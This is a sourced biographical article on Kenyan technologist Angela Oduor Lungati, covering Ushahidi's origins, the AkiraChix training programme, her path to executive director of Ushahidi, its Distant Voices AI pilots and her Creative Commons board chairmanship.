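# Angela Oduor Lungati: from Kenyan software developer to executive director of Ushahidi

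## University, Ushahidi's beginnings and the founding of AkiraChix, 2008 to 2011

Angela Oduor Lungati is a Kenyan technologist and the executive director of Ushahidi, a nonprofit technology organisation in Nairobi. Her World Economic Forum biography also lists her as board chair of Creative Commons, a nonprofit whose standard licences let creators share their work on stated terms, and as a board member of ROOST, which builds open-source tools for online safety. Sources up to about 2015 call her Angela Oduor.

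### How Ushahidi began

Lungati has spent most of her working life at Ushahidi, but she did not found it. The organisation, whose name is Swahili for "testimony", grew out of the violence that followed Kenya's presidential election of December 2007. More than 1,000 people died, according to *Kenya's referendum live updates* (Global Voices, 2010). The government banned live broadcasting, arguing that false or biased reports would provoke more ethnic violence, and much of the mainstream press censored itself.

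Ory Okolloh recounts in *Ushahidi, or 'testimony'* that she asked readers of her political blog to send her what they were seeing, and the volume soon overwhelmed her. On 3 January 2008 she appealed to Kenyan programmers to help build a website where people could report incidents anonymously, online or by text message, and see them on a map. Volunteers came forward within a day or two, and the site went live less than a week later. Between 15 and 20 developers contributed, most of them Kenyan, and nobody funded the work.

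In the Open Knowledge Foundation's interview *When embracing open source one must be intentional about being inclusive* (2024), Lungati says that five Kenyan bloggers responded to a "nationwide media blackout" with a platform that took reports by text, email or Twitter. Okolloh, who unlike Lungati was there, describes a narrower ban, on live coverage, and says that reports came in by text message or through the website. She writes that over 250 people began to share information through the site. Ushahidi later claimed 45,000 users in Kenya on its website, according to the Earth Institute's *Mapping peace, protests and violence around the Kenyan referendum* (2010). The larger figure probably includes people who only looked at the map.

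A text message reached that map in several steps. A witness sent it to a local phone number. FrontlineSMS, a free program for handling texts in bulk, passed it to the Ushahidi platform, where a team member entered it by hand as a report. To check reports, the team phoned or emailed the sender where it could, and compared anonymous reports with other sources such as the mainstream press. It rejected whatever looked plainly false or inflammatory. If a report seemed credible but nobody could confirm it, the team published it with a note that it was unconfirmed. The report then appeared on the map at the place it described, and an administrator could text a reply to the sender. Lungati joined a 2010 deployment, meaning a use of the platform for a particular event, in which volunteers did much of this work and also sorted the reports into categories such as "tensions" or "peace efforts".

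Crowdsourcing means gathering information from many members of the public instead of a few appointed observers. Okolloh accepted that it would let in false reports but argued that the volume of reports would correct them. She gave the example of Garissa, a town in the north-east, where someone reported violence and within hours several other people wrote in to say there was none.

That kind of correction works only when many people contribute, which does not always happen. In 2008 Ushahidi won funding from Humanity United, an organisation that works against slavery and mass atrocities, to rebuild the site as open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use, change and share. The team released a test version in October and tried it the next month on the conflict in eastern Congo. It received fewer reports than expected. Okolloh mentions power cuts that left phones uncharged, people who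 could not afford to send a text, fear of reprisals, and weariness with organisations that had collected information before and changed nothing.

### Strathmore University and iHub

Lungati studied business information technology at Strathmore University in Nairobi, first in a diploma course and then for a bachelor's degree, which she earned with first-class honours, according to her 2013 interview with The Way Women Work, *African Woman Tech Entrepreneur Develops Software & Women*. In Hewitt's *Pathways to Impact*, an interview for the nonprofit data.org, she describes the degree as a mix of computer science and business courses and says the programme aimed to produce technology leaders for Kenya. When Hewitt asked whether anything in her education had led her towards social causes, Lungati thought that little or nothing had. She had taken coursework in ethics and philosophy, but said that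 seeing the problems Kenyan society faced influenced her most.

Nairobi was a good place to study computing. Kenya had laid hundreds of miles of fibre-optic cable, Google and IBM had opened offices, and there were plans for a $7 billion technology hub outside the capital, according to GBH's *Kenyan Women Create Their Own Geek Culture* (2012). Developers met at iHub, a shared workspace that opened in 2010. A regular visitor wrote in SiliconANGLE's *Akira What?* (2013) that people there ranged from first-year students to the heads of multinational companies.

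In Lungati's third year at Strathmore, Jessica Colaco, then iHub's manager, introduced her to iHub, where she interned from April to June 2010. Many of Ushahidi's staff and volunteers used the same building, and within weeks of the internship Lungati was volunteering for Ushahidi too.

### The referendum of August 2010

On 4 August 2010 Kenyans voted on a new constitution, and about 70 per cent approved it. Ushahidi and several Kenyan and international organisations set up a deployment called Uchaguzi, Swahili for "election", to collect reports of irregularities, violence and peace efforts. The fullest account is the Knight Foundation's *Uchaguzi* (2012), a case study by Jennifer Chan of the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative. Ushahidi took part in the evaluation and had received money from the Knight Foundation, so the study's conclusion that the project "was a success" deserves some caution,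 and the study's own figures are less favourable than that conclusion.

Reports came from trained election monitors and from the public. The monitors, about 550 of them, belonged to CRECO, a Kenyan consortium for civic education on constitutional reform. They carried a card with 48 numbered types of incident and texted the number that matched what they saw. Members of the public could text in their own words, for five shillings. Texts from a separate project in Kibera, a large informal settlement in Nairobi, give an idea of what such messages were like. Map Kibera's *Reviewing the Referendum Reports* (2010) reproduces one that arrived at 6.49 in the morning, about young people who had been waking the neighbourhood with vuvuzelas since four.

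Uchaguzi received 2,525 messages, 1,778 of them on the day of the vote, and volunteers turned them into 1,523 reports. Of these reports, 49 per cent fell under "Everything Fine", 17 per cent under "Tensions" and 6 per cent under "Peace Efforts". The team verified 51 per cent of the reports. Global Voices quotes an earlier count, from just after one o'clock that morning, when there were only 413 reports and almost 80 per cent had been verified.

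Only 149 reports, about one in ten, were labelled "action taken". Some of the others needed no action because they described no problems. But the platform marked 1,515 of the 1,523 reports as "actionable", which made the label useless for picking out the urgent ones. Chan attributes this to the partners never having agreed on what the word meant. When the system did work, it was quick. Monitors reported posters that showed the wrong voting colours, others in the CRECO network confirmed it with photographs, and the electoral commission helped to have the posters taken down.

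The volunteers worked at iHub and at CRECO's offices, with a few at home over Skype. They read, categorised and mapped incoming messages, and in the morning they also phoned monitors who were unsure how to send a report. They improvised for much of the day. The organisers had planned to run everything on a new platform, Huduma, but dropped it three weeks before the vote because it was not ready. They had also meant to keep the monitors' messages separate from the public's, so that one could confirm the other, but the software could not do this. A parallel peace-monitoring project, Uwiano, then sent in a large number of messages without time stamps, which volunteers copied into spreadsheets to look for urgent cases by eye. Because all the messages ended up in one stream, the totals by source remain uncertain. The case study reports 1,900 text messages, while Saunderson-Meyer (2010), in *New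 Media Tools Play Pivotal Role in Kenya's Constitution-Making*, reports over 1,400 sent to the project's own number.

Lungati does not describe her own tasks that day in either interview. She told Hewitt that volunteering let her see "the power of technology for social good firsthand". She said that when she graduated a year later, she went back to the team and asked how she could use her technical skills, which led to an internship in 2011.

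### AkiraChix

Linda Kamau was the technical lead on Uchaguzi and recruited Nairobi developers as volunteers. She had worked on an earlier Ushahidi deployment for elections in Burundi. Kamau and Lungati already knew each other from AkiraChix, a nonprofit for women in technology that they had helped start that spring.

TechCabal's *Women In Tech* (2014), an interview with the founders, dates AkiraChix to 24 April 2010. It names seven women. Four of them, Kamau, Lungati, Judith Owigar and Marie Githinji, were directors of AkiraChix by 2014. The other three were Colaco, Linet Kwamboka and Lillian Nduati. Nation's *Female techies share what it's like to run a technology business*, from about 2015, reports that there were twelve co-founders and that eight dropped out as the young organisation lost its classroom and ran short of money.

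Accounts of how the four met differ. Lungati says in the 2013 interview that she got to know her co-founders during her iHub internship. Owigar told Hawken (2015), in *Judith Owigar*, that three of the four had been developers at the same web firm and that the idea began there. Both accounts can be true if the three colleagues were Owigar, Kamau and Githinji. That seems likely, since Lungati was still a student, though Owigar did not say which three she meant. Africa Renewal's *Young women breaking into the male-dominated ICT world* (2017) says that all four met at iHub in March 2010 and launched AkiraChix the same week. This account is harder to accept because it puts the meeting before Lungati's internship and describes all four women as graduates, though Lungati had not yet graduated.

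Accounts do agree on why AkiraChix was founded. At the launch of iHub, the founders noticed that only a handful of the people in the room were women. AkiraChix later put women's share of Kenya's technology sector at 15 per cent, in MIT Solve's *She Builds. She Serves. She Leads*. Owigar told SiliconANGLE that many men saw no problem, because they thought men outnumbered women by being better at the work. The founders began with monthly meetings for women already in the field. They soon decided to teach as well, and chose young women from Nairobi's poorer districts who had finished school and had little prospect of further study. The group's name comes from the Japanese "Akira", which the founders took to mean energetic and intelligent.

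The first classes met on a bus fitted with computers, which the software company Craft Silicon had lent to the founders. They drove it to Dandora, in the east of Nairobi, to teach 20 girls and one boy. Then the company took the bus back without warning, which Kamau told Nation was their lowest moment. The class moved into a donated office, where the founders taught around their jobs and paid for the students' lunches and bus fares from about 100,000 shillings of their own money. Outside funders later included Google, the World Bank's infoDev programme and the Swedish development agency.

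By 2013 the training had become a free one-year course in basic computing, web development, graphic design and entrepreneurship. AkiraChix also ran two-week holiday camps for secondary-school girls and shorter camps at universities on mobile apps. The university camps were open to men, and Owigar said women made up only 10 per cent of the students at them. Members also mentored students by visiting two girls' secondary schools, Kenya High School and Precious Blood, and holding a yearly careers fair.

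Lungati ran marketing and communication, according to Nation. She wrote about the group's first women's conference, held in November 2014, in htxt's *A look back at the inaugural AkiraChix women's conference* (2014), and was the contact for partners afterwards. Over 300 people came, and Juliana Rotich, then executive director of Ushahidi, gave the keynote. Lungati was AkiraChix's community building director until 2017, according to The Benchmark's *Angela Oduor Lungati is advancing open technology for global good*, an undated article from a Nigerian outlet. The article gives no source for the date, so 2017 is best taken as approximate. Kamau is the one who stayed, and is now AkiraChix's executive director.

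AkiraChix has since grown. Its main programme, codeHive, gives women aged 19 to 24 a year of residential software training. They come from Kenya, Uganda, Rwanda, Tanzania and South Sudan, and from the Kakuma refugee camp. Eighteen students graduated in 2011, and the total had reached 62 by about 2015. The African Visionary Fund, a grant-maker, later counted 305 graduates, and by 2025 Kamau put the number at over 500 in the GitLab Foundation's *Training to Transformation*. That year AkiraChix was preparing to add AI and machine learning to the curriculum.

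Owigar told Disrupt Africa (2015) that 60 per cent of the 2014 graduating class had reported a job or an internship within three months. The African Visionary Fund, using a stricter measure, reports that 70 per cent of graduates were working as junior developers 60 days after codeHive and that incomes had risen by 143 per cent after a year. Kamau says that alumnae earn "up to 6 times" the average income in sub-Saharan Africa, which describes the most successful graduates rather than the typical one. Kamau also said that a $125,000 grant from the GitLab Foundation would help 80 per cent of the 2025 class into well-paid work, but that figure is a target.

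All of these figures come from AkiraChix or its funders, and none compares the graduates with similar women who did not take the course. Because codeHive picks applicants for their drive and promise, some of them would have found better-paid work anyway. The figures are good evidence that most graduates get jobs quickly, but weaker evidence of how much the training adds to their pay. Some alumnae now give money back. In *AkiraChix gave us the platform. Now we're building a legacy*, a fundraising appeal, they commit to raising $250,000 over two years towards a permanent campus that will cost $7 million.

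## From developer to executive director, 2011 to 2019

Lungati joined Ushahidi as a staff member in 2011, a year after volunteering on the referendum deployment, and was its executive director by November 2019. In those eight years she moved from writing the software to working with the people who used it. By her own account she was only a volunteer in 2010, though some summaries of her career date her start as a developer to that year.

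### Developer, 2011 to 2013

Her first post was software development intern. In *Pathways to Impact* she says that she signed on as a junior software developer "a couple of months later". She told The Way Women Work in 2013 that she built new features for the Ushahidi platform, fixed bugs and worked on the documentation. She also handled technical support for Crowdmap, a version of the platform that Ushahidi hosted so that people could set up a map without running their own server. She showed users how the software worked and acted as a link between them and the developers.

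Three of the founders still ran Ushahidi day to day. The organization is based in Nairobi but has nonprofit status in the United States, where it must file a yearly tax return naming its officers. The 2013 return, collected in ProPublica's *Ushahidi Inc*, lists Juliana Rotich as executive director, Erik Hersman as director of strategy and operations, and David Kobia as director of technology. Revenue fell from $2.8 million in 2011 to less than $0.9 million in 2012, then rose to $3.3 million in 2013.

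In 2013, besides its mapping work, the team was launching BRCK, a rugged device meant to keep people online through power cuts. BRCK later became a separate company. Lungati told Hewitt that BRCK, like Ushahidi, came from "scratching our own itch". The staff lived with frequent blackouts and unreliable internet, and had to make do with equipment designed for countries such as the United Kingdom.

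### From code to community

In April 2013 Lungati became community developer liaison. Her job was to build and mentor a community of outside programmers who wanted to contribute to Ushahidi's open-source software. Such programmers need to know what the core team is doing and whom to ask for help. Part of the job was hosting meetings. At 9 p.m. Nairobi time on 20 May, she ran a one-hour audio call about the latest development work, according to Meetup's *Ushahidi Developer Community Call* (2013). The hour changed from month to month to suit different time zones.

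She next mentions the title of community manager, without giving a date. It may be her shorthand for the liaison post rather than a separate job. In *Pathways to Impact* she describes the role as a bridge between the people who build the technology and the people who use it, much as she described her Crowdmap work in 2013.

In explaining the move, she says she started on the software team but "found that I would lean into supporting the users". She calls herself naturally sociable, counts helping people among her core values, and says she realised only later in her career how useful this had been.

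The 2013 interview with The Way Women Work partly supports her account. She was already spending some of her time on user support and had just taken a job that mostly involved working with other people. But when asked about her ambitions, she said she wanted enough technical skill to count as a good software engineer, and eventually to become a leading woman in Kenya's technology industry. She probably moved away from code gradually, and does not seem to have thought of it then as a change of career.

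### Director of community engagement

Lungati then became director of community engagement, though the date of her appointment is uncertain. She held the title by February 2018, when she spoke at a TEDx event at Kamiti prison, near Nairobi. An undated profile by INvolve, a diversity consultancy, lists the same title and "over 7 years experience", which would date the profile to 2017 or 2018 if those years are counted from her volunteering or her internship.

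She described the job as building partnerships with other organisations, bringing new people into the community, and arguing for open source as a central part of Ushahidi's strategy. INvolve adds that she supported and built programmes for users and contributors around the world, mentored several female colleagues, and was on a team that drew up flexible-working policies for all staff. The liaison post had mainly involved programmers, while this one also involved users and partner organisations.

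She also explained Ushahidi to the public in a TEDx talk, *How the crisis response tool Ushahidi gives voice to the people*. Its published description presents the platform as a way for responders to sort reports quickly, coordinate several agencies and follow changes on a live map. The description is promotional, and sorting reports had been much harder than this suggests in the 2010 referendum deployment.

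In her slides for FOSS4G, a conference on open-source mapping software, Lungati (2018) argued that people all over the world use open-source software but its contributors do not yet reflect that audience. Her main evidence was a 2017 survey by GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Men made up 95 per cent of the respondents and women 3 per cent. A quarter of the women had come across unwelcome language or content, compared with 15 per cent of the men, and 6 per cent of the women had experienced unwanted sexual advances, compared with 3 per cent of the men. The percentages for women rest on a small part of the sample, but the imbalance between men and women is harder to dismiss, because Lungati also gave a figure of 3 per cent for women among the more than one million contributors to the world's largest open geographic database, evidently OpenStreetMap.

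She proposed a code of conduct, accessible communication, events planned with diversity in mind, and support for groups already working on the problem. She also discussed the survey's finding on documentation, which contributors value highly and projects often neglect, even though it helps newcomers join. She had worked on documentation herself as a junior developer.

Women made up half of Ushahidi's team and half of its board, according to the slides. The board figure matches the 2018 tax return, which lists four directors, two of them women. The slides also list about 130 countries and territories, presumably places where people had used the platform. That is fewer than the "over 159 countries" Ushahidi claimed in its tax returns for 2017, 2018 and 2019, which Civic Intelligence reproduces in *Ushahidi Inc*.

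When Hewitt asked about obstacles early in her career, Lungati said they had not come from within the organisation. She credited the founders and other leaders with deliberately trying to make the staff representative of the people Ushahidi serves. She was speaking of her own experience, and a colleague had described a very different one in 2017.

### The crisis of 2017 and Nat Manning's tenure

In May 2017 an employee complained to the board that the executive director, Daudi Were, had sexually harassed her at a staff retreat that January. She resigned the next month. Nation's *'Silicon Savannah' boss battles sexual harassment claims* reported that Were denied making inappropriate advances to her or any other employee. Three board members heard both sides on 5 July. According to Quartz, the board dismissed Were on 22 July, apologised to the former employee and named chief operations officer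 Nat Manning interim executive director. Neither report mentions Lungati.

Were had held the post only since October 2015, when he succeeded Rotich. Manning led Ushahidi for about as long, from July 2017 until some time in 2019, though his title varied. The tax return for 2017 lists him as interim executive director and then CEO, and he signed it as CEO on 5 June 2018, as Civic Intelligence shows. TechRadar's *Ushahidi* also calls him CEO, while the returns for 2018 and 2019 list him as executive director.

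During his tenure, Ushahidi also worked on a second product. In April 2018 it released a test version of TenFour, an application that lets team members check on one another in an emergency, according to TechMoran. The application was previously called RollCall and Ping. Ushahidi also held design workshops based on imaginary scenarios. At one in Seattle, a team prototyped a feature for finding lost schoolchildren.

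Meanwhile, Ushahidi was running low on money. Its revenue fell from $3.5 million in 2017 to $2.1 million in 2018, when it spent $2.7 million. Making All Voices Count, a programme that funded work on open government, ended that year, as did Ushahidi's sponsorship of Gearbox, a Nairobi workshop for people who build hardware. The tax return reproduced by Civic Intelligence shows net assets of $26,333 at the end of 2018, down from $632,348 a year earlier. Amended figures put the 2018 total at about $226,000, enough for about a month of spending at that year's rate.

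Ushahidi cut its spending by 47 per cent in 2019, to $1.4 million, and finished the year with a surplus of about $283,000. Almost half of the year's revenue came from a sale of assets for $800,000, without which Ushahidi would have lost more than half a million dollars.

### Appointment as executive director

Lungati took over in 2019, though the month is uncertain. The earliest firm evidence is the tax return for 2018, which she signed as executive director on 6 November 2019. That return names Manning as the person who keeps the organisation's books, and the next one, which Civic Intelligence also reproduces, names Lungati. She had therefore probably taken over shortly before she signed. In 2019 Manning received about four-fifths of what Ushahidi had paid him in 2018, which would also fit a departure in the autumn, although a pay cut would explain it equally well.

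The Benchmark reports, without giving a source, that Lungati served for a time as co-executive director before her appointment. She does not mention such a post in her account of her career in *Pathways to Impact*, and none of the tax returns lists a co-executive director. The returns are weak evidence against it, though, because the 2019 return does not list Lungati as an officer at all, even though she was executive director by that November. She and Manning could have shared the job for a few months in 2019, but the claim rests on The Benchmark alone, without confirmation from Ushahidi.

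Lungati told Hewitt that the board chose her after it had re-evaluated the organisation's future and "focused on taking it back to its roots". She had long argued that Ushahidi should learn what its users needed and build tools that suited them, and she thinks this made her a stronger candidate. She said "I was the one that they came to", which suggests that the board approached her. She describes her concern for users as a personal quality that became "a muscle I built while working at Ushahidi".

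Lungati does not say what prompted the review or what the board thought Ushahidi had drifted away from. The board's membership may help explain the wording, since three of its four voting members in 2019, Hersman, Kobia and Rotich, were founders. They had started with a single tool that let ordinary people report what was happening around them, and by 2018 Ushahidi was also developing TenFour, a tool for teams to keep track of their own members. Money may also have mattered, since an organisation with so little in reserve had good reason to narrow its work. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, and the only account of the board's reasons comes from Lungati, whom it appointed. Her record does fit that account, since by 2019 she had spent six years working mainly with Ushahidi's users and outside developers.

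## Leading Ushahidi since 2019

Lungati took over an organisation that was about to split. In her application to MIT Solve, from about 2020, she says that nearly half of Ushahidi's 20 staff wanted to leave with a research project and set up on their own. The board asked her to lead the rest of the organisation towards open-source work. She also explains the drift that she left vague in her interview with Hewitt, saying that Ushahidi had "inadvertently left our community behind" while trying to earn more of its own income. The departure might explain the sale of assets in 2019, though she does not mention a sale.

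By the time of the application, Ushahidi had 11 staff in seven countries, about half of them developers, designers or product managers. Three-quarters of the staff were women, up from half in 2018. Lungati says she brought the team into major decisions, made it clearer who was responsible for what, and introduced policies to protect staff's physical and mental health.

### Lowering the barriers

A biography from WAN-IFRA, the news publishers' association, credits Lungati with a strategic shift that made Ushahidi's tools easier to get and so increased their use. Part of the shift concerned price. The Ushahidi platform has long been free to download, but running it requires a server and someone to maintain it. So Ushahidi also sold hosted accounts, at prices that depended on the type of customer, according to the human rights group Rights CoLab. Grassroots organisations could get a free account,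 but they had to apply and show that they qualified, according to an undated Ushahidi introduction to the software.

On 17 March 2020 Ushahidi (2020) announced that it would waive the fee for its basic hosted plan for 90 days and give everyone on the plan access to all features. Rights CoLab reports that it later extended the waiver to 11 April 2021. Lungati told MIT Solve that the waiver fitted the new strategy and that use of the platform had increased, and she proposed to keep providing the tools for free. The pandemic was also creating demand for maps, so it is hard to say how much of the increase was due to the waiver.

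Ushahidi already hosted maps for other people through Crowdmap in 2013, and it was selling a hosted plan when it announced the waiver. Rights CoLab's report that Ushahidi built a cloud-based version of the platform in response to COVID-19 is therefore doubtful.

People sending reports faced other barriers. By 2020 the platform accepted reports by web, email, text message, social media, WhatsApp, a mobile app and USSD, the menus that open on even a basic phone when someone dials a short code. For a climate project in Tana River County, in eastern Kenya, Ushahidi obtained dedicated text and USSD codes from the phone company Safaricom and made them free for senders, as it recounts in *Tana River Climate Change Livelihoods Restoration Project*. In the 2010 referendum deployment, people had paid for their texts. Ushahidi and its partners also trained residents to use the codes. World Vision Kenya,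 which ran the project, could then see on a map what people in each place wanted done about their natural resources, according to GSMA (2023). GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, helped pay for documenting the work.

Before her appointment, Lungati had argued for supporting users and outside programmers. She says she raised money for this through a partnership with the Digital Impact Alliance's Open Source Center, which began in 2018. During the pandemic, Ushahidi appealed to volunteer technologists in *Specific tasks needed for COVID19-support*. It listed the tasks in rough order of priority, starting with writing a blog post about using the platform.

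Ushahidi's current plan, the *Five Year Strategy*, was last updated in July 2024 and sets a goal of "raising 20 million voices". In December 2023, Ushahidi's home page had described these as additional voices, to be raised by 2026. The strategy focuses on accountable government and elections, humanitarian crises, and human rights. It commits Ushahidi to improving the platform and offering larger clients a paid advisory service that covers questions beyond the technology. Other users are to get case studies, better documentation, webinars and a place to exchange advice.

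Ushahidi says in the strategy that it will mainly measure activity on the platform, because the results depend on its partners. This division of responsibility is reasonable, but it means Ushahidi could reach 20 million voices without any official acting on them.

### A pandemic deployment: Frena la Curva

Early in the pandemic, people set up more than 460 COVID-19 deployments of Ushahidi in a single month, according to Impact Europe's biography of Lungati. One of the largest efforts was Frena la Curva ("brake the curve"), which the open-government laboratory of Aragon's regional government started in Spain in March 2020 with volunteers and civic groups. Kaleidos, a cooperative that uses Ushahidi's software, promoted its map.

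ESMARTCITY (2020) describes how the system handled requests for help. Someone who could not leave home filled in a form to ask for help, such as shopping or medicine. One of 20 moderators checked that the request was safe and credible, and the team tried to find an organisation that could help before putting the request on the map. It then appeared as a red pin that neighbours could see and respond to. Orange pins marked requests made on behalf of somebody else. Green pins marked offers, such as walking a dog, taking out rubbish or keeping someone company by phone, and blue pins showed services such as pharmacies with changed opening hours.

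By 7 April people had posted about 8,000 requests and offers. That total does not show how many people got help, since it combines requests with offers and some requests may have gone unanswered. The organisers wrote in OECD's *Stop the curve, initiatives by all and for all, against COVID19*, submitted on 26 March, that reaching the most vulnerable people was one of their main challenges.

The model still spread quickly. Innovation in Politics' *Brake the Curve* reports that more than 2,000 people took part and that groups in 22 countries used the project's tools. In *Cartographies of Negotiation*, Calvo and Treré (2025) examined 13 of the maps and interviewed 15 organisers from 14 countries. Most of the local groups had built their maps with Ushahidi, and some organisers already knew the software. The groups changed the categories to suit local needs. Colombia's map, for instance, had a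 category for local suppliers, and Uruguay's project focused on hunger and unemployment because lockdown began there before any peak in infections.

Organisers told Calvo and Treré that, even with free hosting, using the maps took technical skill and spare time, and that women, racialised communities and poorer people were less likely to use them. The Brazilian group struggled to find anyone who could reliably build a map with Ushahidi, so it ran a forum instead. Elsewhere, much of the help went through WhatsApp groups, forums and social media. Calvo and Treré studied the organisers' views and did not measure how much help people received, so the case for Frena la Curva rests more on its rapid spread than on proven results.

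Cisco's *A Social Good Data Platform Transforming Global COVID Response Through Citizen Engagement* reports that a map from Map Kibera's Ushahidi deployment in Kenya helped the government decide where to install handwashing stations. Cisco was one of Ushahidi's funders, and it does not name the officials or the sites.

### Where "over 140 countries" comes from

Lungati's World Economic Forum biography describes a "global COVID-19 response across 140 countries". The Benchmark applies the 140-country figure more broadly, to the use of Ushahidi's tools under her leadership, with the pandemic as one example.

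The World Economic Forum's version fits the other evidence better. Rights CoLab gives 1,400 deployments in 120 countries for 2020, and Cisco, writing somewhat later, gives over 1,800 in more than 130 countries since the pandemic began. The figure of 140 countries looks like a later update of the same count. It is too low to cover all use since 2008, because Ushahidi had already claimed more than 159 countries in its tax return for 2017. For the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *The Ushahidi Platform*, Ushahidi supplied a total of over 200,000 uses in over 160 countries.

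So the figure most likely counts countries where somebody set up at least one deployment during the pandemic. Some of those deployments may have been unrelated to the virus, since both Rights CoLab and Cisco appear to count all new deployments in the period. The figure also doesn't measure how much each map was used, so a country with one barely used map would count as much as Spain.

All of these totals come from Ushahidi, and at least one is wrong. Ushahidi's home page in December 2023 listed 200,000 deployments but only 50,000 posts, whereas Lungati had told MIT Solve of more than 50 million reports. The "50K" on the page is probably a misprint for "50M".

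### Money and the constraints Lungati names

In *Pathways to Impact*, Lungati names sustained funding as a challenge for Ushahidi and says a woman leading an organisation from the Global South can find it harder to raise money. She also thinks women in leadership face "an impossibly high bar". In her view, they have to be careful about which failures they allow themselves, because people may forgive a man more readily, and watch their reactions at work in case colleagues call them emotional.

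Ushahidi's accounts support what she says about funding. Without the asset sale, it would have made a large loss in 2019, and the next year it gave up income by waiving fees as demand rose. Cisco contributed an extra $100,000 for the pandemic, less than a month's spending at the 2019 rate. Rights CoLab reports that Ushahidi also began asking individuals for small regular donations. By late 2023 its home page named the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott among its supporters, and Ushahidi says grants paid for the work on its five-year strategy.

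Her point about women leaders is harder to check against the accounts. She speaks in general terms and does not describe a lost grant or a funder who treated her differently. Ushahidi was also short of money under Manning, so its financial trouble alone cannot show that funders judged her more harshly.

### How Distant Voices works

Ushahidi had more reports to process because it had made them easier to send. For one Kenyan election deployment, 91 digital volunteers processed the reports, according to the World Justice Project. To develop its first AI models, Ushahidi joined a programme in 2023 run by Dataminr, a company that uses AI to produce alerts about unfolding events. Lungati said in a discussion published by Dataminr that she saw a chance to "ease the pain of manual data processing". The partners later extended the models from elections to disaster preparedness and climate work (Dataminr,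 2025).

Ushahidi's Distant Voices system uses AI to collect and analyse what communities tell the organisation. Ushahidi (2026) argues that people already describe their lives in voice notes, pictures and messages in local languages, but that most data systems cannot use this material because they are designed for structured answers in a dominant language.

Suppose a farmer wants to report that floodwater has ruined her crop. She records a voice note in her own language and sends it through a channel she already uses, without filling in a form. Ushahidi's account does not explain in detail how the software analyses the recording, but it presumably has to turn speech into text, and perhaps translate it, before comparing it with other people's messages. The software then looks for patterns across all the messages, such as many complaints about blocked drains in the same district. An official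 receives the pattern as a finding and can trace it back to the original messages.

The link to the original message matters because AI can misunderstand a speaker, and Lungati writes that many systems struggle with African languages. Someone who knows the language can listen to the recording and check whether the finding is fair. But the link could also identify the speaker, which is a risk particularly for people who complain about the officials reading the results. In its March 2020 announcement, Ushahidi told users to avoid storing any personal information they did not absolutely need. Removing the sender's name from the message would reduce the risk, though a voice or a detail of the story could still identify someone.

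Ushahidi says the system preserves consent, but its account of 2025 does not explain what speakers agree to or whether they can later withdraw. A speaker who agrees to let a county hear about a flood has not thereby agreed to let a company train an AI model on the recording. Lungati treats this kind of AI training as an unsettled issue in her post *Angela Oduor Lungati on rethinking openness in the age of AI*.

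### The pilots of 2025

Ushahidi tested Distant Voices in two climate projects in 2025. It reports more than 9,500 submissions from Nigeria and over 103,000 voices from Siaya County, in western Kenya.

The Nigerian pilot was almost certainly the Climate Equity Project, which Ushahidi ran with NetHope, an association of aid organisations, and YARN, a Nigerian youth network. Press reports of the project do not name Distant Voices, but the country, year and subject match. The partners launched it in Ibadan on 30 June and planned to gather data from 5,000 people in Oyo, Osun and Ondo states, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Stakeholders urge sharing of community experiences on climate change impacts* (2025).

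David (2025) reports in *Climate Crisis* that YARN said the project had engaged over 5,000 people. If so, many of them probably made more than one submission. David also reports that trained enumerators collected the data, so at least some participants spoke to a visiting enumerator instead of sending a message on their own initiative. This makes the pilot a weaker test of whether people will use the system unprompted.

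People complained of flooding, heavy rain, poor drainage and a lack of government help, and some communities reported drought. They suggested planting trees, changing farming methods and using less plastic. Rhoda Omenya, Ushahidi's implementation manager, told David that sentiment analysis, which uses software to judge the feeling in a text, had shown that "Nigerians are frustrated about climate change". The data came from only three neighbouring states, so the finding applies at most to those states, and even there it depends on how the enumerators chose whom to ask.

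In November the partners took the results to meetings in Akure and Ibadan for participants to check. Government representatives attended the Ibadan meeting, which Omenya took to mean that "they agreed with the data outputs", according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Groups urge unity to fight climate change impacts* (2025). Attendance is weak evidence of agreement, and no government had yet changed a policy because of the project. Omenya still hoped to present the final report to officials, and The Guardian Nigeria's *Climate Equity Project warns of deepening crisis* also describes its use in planning as a future step.

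Ushahidi claims more for Siaya, where it says the voices were "integrated into county planning processes". CGIAR's *Unlocking Financial Opportunities for Locally Led Climate Action* (2024) describes ward and county climate committees, set up under a World Bank programme, that could have received them. But Ushahidi does not name a project, budget or decision that changed, or say how it recruited people. Siaya had about 993,000 inhabitants at the 2019 census, so if the 103,000 voices were separate people, they would be roughly one in ten, a remarkable reach for a pilot. The number of people could be much smaller if "voices" means messages.

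Ushahidi also says that participation increased and institutions became more engaged in both places. It gives no earlier figures and doesn't compare the results with a similar area or an ordinary survey, so there is no way to tell how much Distant Voices contributed. The two pilots gathered about 112,500 submissions, just over 0.5 per cent of the strategy's goal of 20 million voices, although other deployments also count towards that goal.

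According to Ushahidi, Distant Voices had moved "from prototype to platform" by the end of 2025. But in her undated post, which appears to be from 2026, Lungati says Ushahidi is still working towards launching it. She presents Distant Voices as an extension of the existing service and wants it to include a shared pool of data from past deployments. Ushahidi has not yet decided who would govern that pool, what licence would cover it, or how the people who supplied the data would benefit.

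## Board roles, honours and public positions on open technology and AI

Lungati joined the board of Creative Commons, the licensing organisation, in October 2021. She was one of three new directors, with Glenn Otis Brown and Jeni Tennison, according to TechTrendsKE's *Ushahidi's Executive Director and AkiraChix co-founder Angela Oduor joins the Creative Commons* (2021). Creative Commons selected them through an open nomination process that drew on advice from its worldwide network.

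### The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team

A year later Lungati ran for the board of the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, whose volunteers map disaster areas and other poorly mapped places on OpenStreetMap, a free map that anyone can edit. She lost, probably finishing fourth in a contest for three seats, because according to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Humanitarian OSM Team/Board Elections 2022* (2022), Anni Beukes reached the winning threshold only after Lungati was eliminated and her votes were transferred. Lungati joined the board that October, when Courtney Clark resigned.

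She served on the Humanitarian OSM Team's board from October 2022 until at least the autumn of 2024, but it is unclear exactly when she left. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Humanitarian OSM Team/Board Elections 2024* (2024) shows that her seat came up for election in September 2024. Creative Commons still described her as a board member that December, so either she had won another term or Creative Commons was using an old biography. The World Economic Forum now lists the role among her past ones.

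### Chair of Creative Commons

On 30 October 2024 Lungati became chair of the Creative Commons board for a two-year term. Her fellow directors elected her to succeed Delia Browne, an Australian copyright lawyer, and she was the first chair from Kenya (Creative Commons, 2024). The organisation was starting a new strategic plan, and Lungati said she was keen to support its move towards "movement building alongside a global community".

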